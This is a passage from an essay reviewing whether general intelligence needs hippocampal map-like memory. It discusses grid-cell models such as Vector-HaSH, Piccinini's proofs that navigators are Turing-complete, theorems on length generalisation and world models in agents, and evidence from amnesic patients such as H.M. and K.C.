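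The scaffold's capacity comes from the way groups of grid cells combine. In one version, three groups repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps along each of two dimensions, so they have 3 × 3 = 9, 4 × 4 = 16 and 5 × 5 = 25 possible states. The model needs only 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 grid cells, but the groups' states can combine in 9 × 16 × 25 = 3,600 ways, and each combination drives its own pattern in the hippocampal cells. Each extra group adds to the number of cells but multiplies the number of combinations. Chandra and colleagues estimate that ten groups of 100 states each would give about 10²⁰ combinations with roughly a thousand cells.

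Each combination is also stable. If noise disturbs the hippocampal pattern, the activity passes to the grid cells, which can settle only into one of their permitted states, and their return signal restores the original pattern. This worked even when the noise was several times as strong as the pattern. Learning on a tiny unbroken stretch of combinations is enough to make them all stable. Chandra and colleagues infer that a young animal exploring a small area could set up its scaffold for life. When they replaced the grid patterns with random ones, the generalisation beyond the learned stretch almost disappeared.

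The model stores an item by assigning it a random scaffold state and linking that state to the content cells active at the time. When the model is given a fragment or blurred copy of the item, the content cells produce a rough hippocampal pattern, the scaffold corrects it to the exact state, and the return connections rebuild the item. Chandra and colleagues compare the scaffold to a clothesline that can hold any clothes.

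Tests compared the capacity of Vector-HaSH with that of Hopfield networks, the standard model of associative memory. In a Hopfield network, the units connect to one another, and the stored items determine the states into which the network settles. A network of N units can store about N items perfectly, but adding a few more makes it lose everything, including the items it could recall before. Vector-HaSH can perfectly recall as many items as it has hippocampal cells. Beyond that point it loses detail gradually, and doubling the number of items roughly halves the information it recovers about each. On natural images it also beat an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, even though the autoencoder was the same size and training could adjust all of its connections. These comparisons are only among neural networks, and an ordinary computer disk also avoids sudden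 loss without having grid cells.

Events unfold in time, and the map helps most when the model stores sequences. Chandra and colleagues first tried a Hopfield-type network in which each pattern triggers the next, and it failed within about 50 steps. Using the scaffold to clean up each pattern extended this to about 100. When each scaffold state instead had to recall the whole next state, the model failed after about 30. The version that worked used the grid cells' ability to track movement. Each state recalled only a displacement, two numbers that shift the grid pattern as walking would, and the model reproduced a sequence of 14,000 states with a scaffold of the same size.

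They argue that whether a step succeeds depends on how much information the present state must supply about the next, and two numbers contain far less information than a whole pattern. To test this, they widened the range of possible displacements, and the share of correct steps fell in proportion to the extra information required. When they attached images to the sequence, the model kept them in the right order throughout, although the details blurred as the sequence grew.

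When Vector-HaSH stores an episode without any spatial layout, its path through the scaffold can be arbitrary, so the distance between two states carries no information about how the two memories are related. This matters for the claim that intelligence needs a map-like format, because the appeal of a map is that it lets you infer things that were never stored. Vector-HaSH can do this in an actual room. After a brief exploration, it predicted the landmarks along a route it had never taken, because every route to a location leads to the same grid state. But when it stores a shuffled pack of cards, the states are only ordered labels, and there is nothing further to infer from them. The model is therefore good evidence that a map can serve as a large, fast memory, but much weaker evidence that a map is the format of reasoning.

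The same mechanism accounts for memory palaces. Once the model has stored more items than it has hippocampal cells, it recalls a familiar building only roughly, but it recalls the same rough version every time. The recalled landmarks are therefore reliable enough to serve as labels, and new items can attach to them as a second scaffold. Exact recall is then limited by the size of the sensory area, which can be much larger than the hippocampus.

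Chandra and colleagues list findings that would undermine the model. One would be that people use different grid patterns when they imagine walking through a childhood home and when they use that home as a memory palace. Another would be that damage to grid cells leaves memory for events intact. Place fields can survive the loss of grid firing, but that does not test the model, which allows for it as long as the animal has sensory cues.

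### Grid cells as a by-product

*A memory model of rodent spatial navigation*, published in *eLife*, explains the brain's map of space in terms of memory instead of the reverse. It proposes that place cells are memories and that the lattice of grid cells results from the way the brain keeps memories distinct.

The paper's example is a driver whose car broke down dangerously on Route 2 in Massachusetts and who thinks of the accident whenever he passes the spot. Someone who recorded from a cell involved in that memory only while he drove along the road would conclude that it was a place cell. A cell that represents car accidents in general would fire there and at the sites of other accidents, so it would have many firing locations, as a grid cell does.

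The triangular pattern arises because an animal forms a new memory when its situation differs enough from the ones it has already stored. In a bare laboratory box, only its position changes, so the stored memories end up about equally far apart. On a flat surface, this produces an approximately triangular lattice, and a consolidation process then evens out the spacing. A grid cell, on this view, responds to something non-spatial that is present throughout the box, such as the 60-hertz hum of the electronics. It fires more at the lattice points because the place cells active there send it feedback. A precise lattice would be rare in nature because it needs a large surface without objects or landmarks.

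Some evidence fits this account. Experimenters have found grid cells that also respond to particular sound frequencies, and some grid cells start to behave as head-direction cells when they lose input from the hippocampus. Nobody has yet tested the account's prediction that a box with two regions that differ in, say, sound should produce two separate grids. The editors and reviewers at *eLife* judged the evidence "solid" and wrote that the work would be stronger if experiments showed that grid cells encode specific non-spatial features. However, Chandra and colleagues cite recordings in which grid cells kept their firing positions relative to one another after experimenters inactivated the hippocampus, even though the pattern over the room broke down. This is hard to explain if feedback from the hippocampus creates the lattice.

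The disagreement affects how far we can rely on the cell-code reading. If Chandra and colleagues are right, the lattice gives the memory its capacity, and a brain without one would need another source of stable labels. If the by-product account is right, an intelligent system that never explored an empty box might have no lattice, and we would learn little about how it remembers from not finding one.

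### Gallistel and King's demand for an addressable memory

The neuroscientist Michael Halassa suggests that following an ambiguous story is a kind of navigation through possible interpretations. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, he adds that storing memories as maps seems very different from how a laptop stores information. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the mathematician Adam King think brain memory is more like a laptop's. *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) argues that any brain capable of what animals do must have a memory that it can write to and read from by address.

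Their argument starts from cases such as the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads straight for its nest. To do this, the ant has to keep a running total of its displacement and add each new stretch to it. Addition needs both numbers at the same place and time, but the ant acquires them at different times, so something must carry the earlier one forward in a form that the next addition can use. An animal that keeps many such quantities, like a jay that hides food in many spots, also needs an address to find the right one, meaning a label that leads to a stored value whatever that value is.

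Gallistel and King consider a system without such a memory, which has a separate internal state for every situation it might need to represent and learns by changing how one state leads to another. To represent ten quantities with 100 possible values each, it would need 100^10, or 10^20, states, whereas a writable memory needs ten slots. The same combinatorial explosion makes Block's look-up machine impossible to build. They also doubt that the brain can store numbers by changing the strength of synapses, the usual account of learning, because a synapse's strength mixes the effects of many past events and there is no evident way to read one number back out of it. They suspect that neurons store numbers in molecules instead.

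The argument about states is strong, and it supports the functional reading of the hippocampal claim. The argument about synapses is weaker, because a scaffold state in Vector-HaSH is nearly an address in Gallistel and King's sense. It is independent of the content, the model can attach any content to it in one exposure, and it leads back to that content later. The model does all this by changing connection strengths. However, its contents blur when it is full, and storing a number exactly enough to calculate with it is harder than recognising a picture.

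Piccinini's proofs are an answer to the claim that cognitive maps are too weak for thought and that the brain must contain something closer to a conventional computer. A critic of maps could draw this further conclusion from Gallistel and King, and Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar charge.

### Counting with two markers

The proofs use the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s, as their benchmark. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. Turing machines can carry out any computation that a computer program can. A type of system is Turing-complete if it can carry out every computation that Turing machines can.

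Piccinini defines three kinds of navigator with an allocentric map and proves that each kind is Turing-complete. Each navigator has a position on the map, a finite set of internal states, and rules for moving and for acting on what it finds. The proofs apply whether the navigator walks or only imagines walking.

The simplest navigator has two movable markers, one on an axis running east from a fixed origin and one on an axis running north. Each marker's distance from the origin represents a number. The navigator can take a step, check whether it is at the origin or at a marker, and push a marker one step, but only when it is at that marker. Without this last restriction, the model would be an ordinary calculating machine with instant access to its registers, and the navigator would not need to walk.

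To add 1 to 2, the navigator starts at the origin with the eastern marker two steps away. It checks for the marker, steps east, checks, steps east, then checks again and finds it. It pushes the marker one step further east, then walks back, checking for the origin before each step and once more on arrival. The marker is now at 3, and the calculation has taken 11 primitive operations. To add 2 and 3, the navigator puts one marker at 2 and another at 3. It then repeatedly moves the first marker one step toward the origin and the second marker one step away from it. When the first marker reaches the origin, the second is at 5.

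Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters and instructions of this kind is Turing-complete. Two counters are enough because several numbers can be packed into one. For example, 600 is 2³ × 3¹ × 5², so it can stand for the list 3, 1, 2. Adding 1 to the first item means doubling the number to 1,200, which the machine can do with the help of its other counter. Piccinini shows that his navigator can carry out each instruction of a two-counter machine, so it is Turing-complete too. But packed numbers grow very quickly, and the navigator has to walk every step of them, so its walks become extremely long.

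### Landmarks as a tape

A more direct construction puts writable labels on landmarks along an endless path. The landmarks serve as the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and the navigator's current position serves as its head. Piccinini concedes that this is essentially a Turing machine described in different words, and that it assumes the path is already ordered.

His remaining model removes that assumption. The landmarks form two long rows, one north of the other, and the navigator can use only what it finds where it stands. Each landmark has one of four types, and the type determines which way the next and the previous landmarks lie:

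| Type | Next landmark | Previous landmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | north | west |
| B | east | south |
| C | south | west |
| D | east | north |

A navigator that always goes to the next landmark zigzags through the plane, moving north, east, south, east, and north again. Nothing in the machine represents the whole route.

Suppose a navigator has to add 1 to the binary number 011, which is 3. The digits are labels on three consecutive landmarks of types A, B and C, so the 0 is in the south-west, the first 1 is directly north of it, and the last 1 is east of that. The navigator starts at the last digit and needs only the usual rule for carrying. At each landmark, it either changes a 1 to 0 and goes to the previous landmark, or changes a 0 or a blank to 1 and stops.

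| Step | Type of landmark | Label found | Label written | Move | Number on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 0 | west | 010 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | south | 000 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | north, then halt | 100 |

The result is 100, which is binary for 4. The last move is there only because every step in the model includes a move. The same rule adds 1 to a binary number of any length. With a longer table of rules, the navigator can do any computation. Piccinini proves that one fixed navigator of this type can imitate any other if the other's description is written on its landmarks.

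The rules belong to a controller that is separate from the map. Piccinini compares this controller with the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supplies goals and plans. So even in the proof, the map alone computes nothing, and anyone who takes these results as a model of the brain has to attribute much of the computation to the prefrontal cortex.

### What the labels are, and who needs them

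Piccinini (2026) presented the result to philosophers and cognitive scientists in *Allocentric Navigation is Turing Complete, and Why It Matters*, published on 16 September 2026 on The Brains Blog, which he founded. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, responded the same day in a commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026). He picked out the claim that symbolic processing "need not be treated as architecturally basic" because the brain could build it from map-like resources it is already known to have.

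Piccinini argues that the labels in his proofs only have to be distinguishable from one another, like pegs of different colours, and do not need the structure of a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply, as they did about networks, that a map which carries out symbolic rules is only the hardware of a classical mind. Piccinini answers that the more the map can do with its own resources, the less reason there is to suppose that a separate symbolic architecture exists beside it. Both sides can accept the theorem but still disagree about which level of description explains thought, and only evidence about real brains could settle that. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that such evidence already rules out Fodor's classical version of a language of thought and best supports a nonclassical one.

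The proofs are less of a challenge to Gallistel and King. They assume that a navigator can rewrite landmarks' labels and read them back without error, and Gallistel and King say the brain must have a memory store like that. Piccinini has shown that a map with such a store can in principle perform any computation, but not how neurons provide the store.

### Idealised navigators and real ones

Piccinini acknowledges that he assumes the map has no edge, landmarks are never mistaken for one another, storage and movement are exact, and the navigator can go on for as long as it needs. He does not attribute these properties to any animal. Unlimited memory is a normal assumption in this branch of mathematics, and no laptop strictly satisfies it. Accuracy is a more serious gap, because a laptop can take billions of steps without an error, and nobody has shown anything similar for a hippocampus.

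People can get around the limits of their memory by writing things down. Piccinini points out that the proofs still hold if some of the landmarks are outside the head. Someone doing long division on paper moves from place to place on the page, reading and changing marks, and Piccinini suggests that the brain may use some of the same mapping and control resources for this as for navigation.

One of Piccinini's own results suggests that universal computation does not require a map. He also proves that an ordinary Turing machine can simulate every one of his navigators, so a machine with a plain tape can compute whatever a map-based system can, given enough time and memory. Maps are still necessary only if the tape counts as a map, and Piccinini does say that a tape is a one-dimensional map in his broad sense of the word. In that sense the claim that general intelligence requires a map is safe,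 but it no longer distinguishes a hippocampus from the memory of a pocket calculator.

Turing-completeness is also common. Piccinini describes his results as "mathematically unsurprising", since in the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky had defined machines that move around a graph and rewrite it. Certain artificial neural networks are Turing-complete if their internal values can be arbitrarily precise. Matthew Cook proved the same for a row of on-off cells, each of which updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, and nobody regards that system as intelligent.

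A Turing-complete system can carry out any computable task once it has the right program, but it need not already have a useful program, be able to find one, or finish running one in a reasonable time. The navigator that added 1 to 011 succeeded because a person had worked out the rule for carrying and put it in the table. A generally intelligent system has to work out such rules itself for new problems, from limited experience and in a reasonable time. The three proofs do not establish what a system must contain to do that.

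## Theorems about what any general learner or agent must contain

Some theorists have tried to prove necessity directly. A child who has learned to add small numbers can go on to add numbers of any length. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) argues that this requires a particular kind of memory, and that the hippocampal system is an example. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals must carry detailed information about its environment. Neither theorem is about brain tissue, so neither could support the organ reading, but both bear on the weaker readings.

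### Coordinates and coincidences

The philosopher Saul Kripke invented a rule called *quus*, which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A child who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus, yet she goes on to add larger numbers correctly. The researchers He and Wu want to know what rules out quus.

They use string reversal as their example. Suppose two learners practise on strings of up to 40 symbols. The first stores each symbol under its position and answers by looking up the positions it needs. On a string of 60 symbols, positions 41 to 60 are new to it, and nothing in its practice determines what it will do with them. The second learner has a counter, which it moves up by one for each symbol it hears. To answer, it looks up the symbol it heard when the counter last showed its current value, says that symbol, and moves the counter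 down by one. After the learner hears A, B and C, the counter is at 3, so the learner says C, moves to 2 and says B, then moves to 1 and says A.

On longer strings the counter reaches new values too, but the learner uses only whether a past value equals the present one. With strings of 0s and 1s, its next action depends on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it hears and which symbol it finds. That makes eight possible situations, and the learner has met them all by the time it has reversed strings of length 2.

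He and Wu call a quantity a coordinate if it keeps taking new values as inputs grow, as a position, a count or a time does. A coincidence is a yes-or-no fact about whether two things are the same, so it has only two possible values at any input size. Their first theorem states that a learner that reads a coordinate while it answers has a twin that behaves identically on all the training inputs and differently on some longer one. One can build the twin from a learner that is correct up to length 40 by changing its answers only where the coordinate exceeds 40, much as quus differs from addition only for larger numbers. No training example distinguishes the two learners, so training could have produced either.

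The theorem also covers learners that read only coincidences. Such a learner has finitely many situations and actions, so it can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule has a smallest input, of finite size, on which it fails. Let N be the size of the largest of these inputs. A learner that is correct on every input up to size N can't be following a wrong rule, so it is correct on every input its memory can hold.

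N may be large, because a learner can use spare internal states to count. If the correct procedure needs 2 states, a learner with 100 can instead follow a rule that works up to length 48 and fails at 49. So restricting a learner to reading coincidences doesn't guarantee that a little practice is enough.

The argument against coordinates also requires the learner to be flexible enough to adopt the twin's rule, a condition the proof states explicitly. A learner that reads a number as a coordinate but can adopt only rules of the form "multiply by *a* and add *b*" needs only two examples to fix the rule for numbers of every size, because no twin has that form. Large neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. Whether a child is, or whether her brain favours simple rules from the start, is an empirical question. If it does favour them, she could read coordinates and still learn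 to add.

### Why the counter becomes a set of rings

A counter that counts up forever needs infinitely many states, but a brain has only finitely many. He and Wu therefore describe a finite counter, which they call a clock. They require that the learner can undo every move, that the order of moves doesn't affect where the clock ends up, and that repeating one basic move reaches every state.

A clock like this has to be a cycle. Once the basic move has taken it through every state, the next repetition must return it to one of them. That has to be the first state, because every other state already has a predecessor, and the learner could not undo the move if two states led to the same one.

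Several small cycles can together replace a large one, as grids with different spacings do. If a ring of 3 states and a ring of 4 advance together from (0,0), they go to (1,1), (2,2), (0,3), (1,0) and so on. They return to (0,0) after 12 moves, so 7 units distinguish 12 moments. Rings of 2 and 4 would return after only 4 moves, because 2 divides 4. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which share no factors, distinguish 2,310 moments with 28 units.

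In the full machine, a controller with a small working memory moves several clocks forward or back, or resets them to zero. At each step, the machine looks up the latest record it made when a clock showed a matching value. The controller uses that record and the current symbol to choose its output and write a new record, but it never receives the clock's value. To reverse a string, it steps a clock backward, and to copy one, it resets the clock and runs it forward again.

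He and Wu match each part to the brain. The rings are grid-cell modules, which are groups of grid cells with a common spacing. Place cells detect coincidences by firing when several modules agree, the hippocampus holds the records, and the prefrontal cortex is the controller. A reset corresponds to touching a wall, and backward and forward replay are clocks running over old records.

Some of the biology fits the theory. In rat pups, entorhinal activity already has the required ring structure at ten days of age, before the eyes open. But place fields can survive the loss of regular grid firing, and place cells appear in development before stable grid fields do. He and Wu answer that a place cell detects agreement among whatever clocks reach it, and that grid modules are only the best known of these. This makes the theory harder to test, because place cells without grids no longer count against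 it. They still predict that damage to the lower part of the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid spacing is largest, should shorten exact memory for sequences the most, even though the upper part has more grid cells. They also say that a replay during which grid activity stood still would refute their account.

### What the trained machines did

He and Wu tested the theory with a controller, a recurrent neural network of 256 units, connected to three clocks with rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. They trained it on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500, using 15 benchmark tasks with three runs each. They compared it with two standard networks, an LSTM and small Transformers trained from scratch. An LSTM carries a running summary of its input from step to step. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, looks up earlier parts of its input by a matching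 operation called attention.

| Network | Training runs | Runs that learned the short strings | Runs that also stayed accurate on longer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with rings | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 45 | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 90 | 19 | 0 |

The machine solved nine tasks. No LSTM or Transformer solved five of them: reversing a string, writing it twice, following the pushes and pops of a stack, writing every second symbol and then the rest, and binary addition. One Transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50.

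The controller has no access to the clocks' values, so the experimenters could swap in larger rings after training. They trained three reversal machines on strings of at most five symbols, then gave them rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, which together distinguish 1,062,347 moments. All three reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Machines trained on strings of at most three symbols did not generalise reliably.

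The machines failed as the theory predicts on strings too long for their clocks. If the clocks distinguish L moments and a string of random 0s and 1s has length n > L, the expected accuracy of reversal is (L + (n − L)/2)/n. With L = 12 and n = 20, the machine stores symbols 13 to 20 under the same clock values as symbols 1 to 8. It returns the last 12 symbols correctly. For symbol 8, it instead outputs symbol 20, the latest record at that clock value, and is right half the time by chance. The same happens with symbols 7 to 1, so the expected score is (12 + 4)/20 = 0.8. Across 81 combinations of machine, clock size and string length, the measured accuracy differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

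Machines that practised binary addition on sums of up to ten symbols learned a quus, a rule that matches addition on some sums but not others. They learned the practised sums perfectly, but got none of 256 sums of hundred-digit numbers right, and their errors were more frequent in the higher digits. Machines that practised on sums of up to twenty symbols got at least 99.2 per cent of the hundred-digit sums exactly right. The ring memory did not prevent the machines from learning the wrong rule, but practising on longer sums did.

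### How much of this is about the hippocampus

The experiments show that supplying a memory of this design lets a trained controller generalise. The controller did not develop the memory itself, and the results do not show that other designs would fail. The supplied memory was also not always enough. According to the theory, evaluating bracketed arithmetic needs only one clock, but the controller did not learn to do it in any run.

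Other kinds of memory also work. A recurrent network attached to a tape scored 100 per cent on the same five tasks at which LSTMs and ordinary Transformers failed, according to published results that He and Wu list beside their own. They acknowledge that the tape is equivalent to their own memory, writing that "a tape is a clock, and its cells are records". A Turing machine reads only the symbol under its head, not the head's position, so it meets their condition, as any computer program can. When He and Wu replaced the rings with plain integer counters, the output was identical on all 2,562 test inputs within the rings' range.

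A finite memory also need not be a cycle. A tape with two ends works just as well as a ring for any input that never brings the head to an end. An ordinary 64-bit counter in a computer is already a cycle, since it returns to zero after 2^64 steps. The theory therefore gives a reason why grid cells would be useful to a brain, but little support for the cell-code reading as a claim about every intelligence.

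Maps are usually valued as a memory format because they reveal relations nobody stored, such as the distance between two places. The memory in this theory resembles a map in having places and moves, but the guarantee rules out this kind of inference. The controller must not read distance, because distance is a coordinate. It may discover only that two places are the same or a few moves apart.

There is more support for the functional reading. The machine needs a store that it can write to in one exposure and search by matching. When the experimenters disabled the look-up, trained machines fell to about chance on all five of those tasks, even on short strings. Some machines did as well without it on parity and modular arithmetic, because those tasks need only a few internal states. The learned rule is stored in the controller, so on this account a patient without a hippocampus would still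 have old rules but could not retain new records.

However, the theorem is about whether one procedure is guaranteed to work on inputs of any length, which is only loosely connected with intelligence. A tiny device that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s works at every length but is not intelligent. A person who loses her place in a long sum without paper may still be very good at solving unfamiliar problems. Solving them requires finding a procedure, and the theorem applies only after a learner has found one that fits.

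### Whether grid cells are the best code

Another approach is to work out the most efficient code for a task and check whether the brain uses it. *A Theory for Efficient Coding of a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation* (Mosheiff, Agmon and colleagues, 2016) calculates how a brain should divide its grid cells among modules to track a moving animal. Relative to a widely spaced grid, the animal's position changes little from one moment to the next, so circuits that read such a grid can collect signals for longer (up to about a second, compared with about a millisecond for the finest grid) and need fewer cells. The theory predicts that the number of cells per module falls sharply as grid spacing grows, which agrees with the trend in recordings.

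That result assumes the brain has grid cells and explains how to allocate them. The 2026 review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* finds that natural versions of the efficiency argument do not produce grid cells in the first place. Place cells are often a better code for position alone, because they are simpler and very informative. They are better in the mathematical limit of unlimited neurons, and the review reports that they can also be better with few neurons. The modular lattice of grid cells makes more sense if the code must also support path integration.

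The case for grid cells depends on the system having a body, or something like one, whose movements it must add up. A reasoner that receives its position from outside, or has no position, would not need to do this. Even for a system that does, the most efficient code may not be the only one that works.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Unlike He and Wu's theorem, which concerns one procedure at many sizes, Richens, Everitt and Abel's concerns many goals in one environment. It challenges the view, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and an intelligent agent can respond to what it senses without an internal copy of it.

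The setting is a simple environment with finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, it must succeed at least half as often.

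Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, an agent that handles goals of depth 101 reveals P to within 0.1, and one that handles depth 10,001 reveals it to within 0.01. A world model here means the list of all these probabilities. An agent can still know little about rare events, because the bound allows an error that is large compared with a small P.

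The extraction method gives the agent a series of choices. Suppose a door opens 30 per cent of the time when the agent pushes it. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, or turn right, then push ten times and have it open more than r times. With r = 2, the chance of at most two openings is about 38 per cent, so a good agent turns right. With r = 3, the chance of at most three is about 65 per cent, so it turns left. The switch at 3 out of 10 shows that the probability is near 0.3, and more pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error.

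The agent's behaviour after the first turn hardly matters, because in either branch the best it can do is go back to the door and push. The proof therefore does not require the agent to remember what has happened to it, and does not support the claim that intelligence needs fast storage of new events.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it can succeed by knowing which action is best without knowing how good that action is. They also tested the extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate.

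### What "contain" means

The conference proceedings list this paper as *General agents need world models*. Its current title, *General agents contain world models*, is closer to what the theorem establishes, which is that the agent's choices determine the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, much as Block's look-up machine passes for a conversationalist. The table would contain a world model in the sense that an observer could calculate one from it.

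This weakens the support for the map-like format. The probabilities record which states lead to which, as a map does, and an agent with access to them could work out new routes. But the theorem doesn't specify whether the agent stores this information as a map, a set of habits or a table, and it doesn't cover grid or place cells. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use "world model" so broadly that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Under that definition, the claim that a general agent must contain a world model is hard to deny and excludes few designs.

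Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot fully see their state. He also shows that far fewer goals are enough. Even in a world where every state looks the same, an optimal agent must still "know" the underlying probabilities, which looks absurd. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent has to bet on things it can't see and may achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know these probabilities. He adds that the result might fail if agents lost credit for being slow, because the best strategy in his proof is to make one bet and then wander at random.

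*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) objects that goals about counting outcomes are unnatural, and that success at them amounts to modelling the individual probabilities. It instead calculates how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment if the agent is optimal for a single ordinary reward. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. This is because there are m^n possible policies, each optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of m^n. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions gives 40 bits. Describing that environment fully takes 1,520 independent probabilities, so 40 bits leave almost all of it open.

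General intelligence lies somewhere between these two settings. It covers far more than one goal, but nobody has shown that it includes the counting goals or equally informative ones. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form an internal model must take.

Richens and colleagues come nearest to the functional reading in their discussion section, outside the proof. They argue that the real world is too open and complex for anyone to learn an accurate model of it in advance, so a general agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts. Such an agent would need a way to take in new experience as it goes, but their argument does not settle whether it must be able to learn from a single exposure.

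## Patients with hippocampal damage

None of the theorems settles whether a generally intelligent system must be able to learn from a single exposure. People with damage to both hippocampi have largely lost that ability, but most of those tested since the 1950s have normal IQ scores. How strongly this counts against the necessity claim depends on when the damage happened, how much tissue it spared and what IQ tests don't measure.

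### H.M. and the other surgical patients

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime, had his first seizures at 10 and major ones from 16. By 27 he could no longer work. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, reaching 8 centimetres back from their tips. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes what happened to him and nine other patients.

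When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined H.M. 19 months after the operation, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had talked to another scientist just before entering the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. On the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test, he scored 112, compared with 104 the month before surgery. Many further tests found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his memory quotient, which like IQ averages 100 in the population, was 67. He could not learn a single difficult word pair, even with practice.

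He was taking an IQ test for the second time and his seizures had become less disabling, so the eight-point rise is not evidence that losing the tissue helped him. More importantly, his score did not fall below its original level, then or later. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports an IQ of 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 to 72.

Most of the other nine were psychiatric patients, which makes their scores harder to interpret, but the pattern was similar. D.C., a doctor, had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70. He thought he had arrived at his hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks, and he did not recognise drawings he had made half an hour earlier. For comparison, a woman whose operation spared the hippocampus had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 125. Another woman lost the hippocampus on one side only, and her memory was poor for a few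 weeks and then recovered. Her IQ was 93 and her memory quotient was 90.

H.M. lost less of his hippocampus than early accounts supposed. Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (*Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain*, 2014) found that much of the dentate gyrus, the CA fields and the subiculum remained, but the entorhinal cortex was almost completely gone. Because the dentate gyrus gets nearly all its input from the entorhinal cortex, the surviving hippocampal tissue may have received few signals, but nobody determined whether it functioned. Annese and colleagues also found widespread damage in the deep white matter and a small lesion in the left frontal lobe.

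H.M. is weaker evidence than his fame suggests against the claim that general intelligence requires a hippocampus. He is better evidence against the claim that it requires the kind of code that grid cells carry, because he reasoned normally for decades after losing almost all of his entorhinal cortex, which contains those cells. Unless some other part of his brain carried a similar code, adults do not need grid cells to use reasoning skills they already have.

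K.C. is a stronger case against the claim that the hippocampus itself is necessary for general intelligence. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of both his hippocampi and damaged several other brain areas. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) lists his IQ as 88 on one Wechsler test and 99 on another in 2003. He scored 102 on a reading test that psychologists use to estimate ability before an injury. He also scored 36 out of 36 for copying a complicated line drawing, but could reproduce none of it after a delay.

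### Growing up with a damaged hippocampus

H.M. and K.C. were adults when they lost their memory. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) described three patients whose brains were injured in childhood, one at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. Their hippocampi were 43 to 61 per cent of normal volume. All three attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range, although researchers had expected damage this early to cause severe intellectual disability. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues later named the condition developmental amnesia.

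Memory for events, however, was impaired. In one experiment, a screen showed 20 objects, each inside its own circle in an irregular array of 40 circles. One of the circles then lit up, and the participant chose which of two objects belonged there. Healthy participants needed 1.7 rounds on average to learn the objects' places, but none of the three patients learned them in ten rounds. Guessing would produce about 100 errors in 200 choices, and the patients made 75, 86 and 95.

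One of the three, Beth, had impaired intellectual development. In an endnote, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues suggest that damage to her white matter was the cause, since scans of the other two showed nothing abnormal outside the hippocampus. That is plausible, but if researchers attribute low intelligence to other damage and count normal intelligence as evidence about the hippocampus, they partly assume their conclusion. Some studies even select patients for normal intelligence. *Impairment on a self-ordered working memory task*, for example, included only patients with an IQ of at least 85.

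*Hippocampal damage and memory impairment in congenital cyanotic heart disease* reports on a better sample, because the patients were chosen by something other than their pattern of abilities. All 40 were born with the heart's two main arteries transposed, which can deprive the brain of oxygen. In 16 of them the hippocampus was more than 10 per cent smaller than in the comparison group. These patients had a mean memory score of 83, and of the four indices that make up an IQ score, only processing speed was significantly below the population average. Their academic skills were not significantly reduced. The 24 patients with normal hippocampi had normal memory but were also slow, so the slowness probably had a cause other than hippocampal damage.

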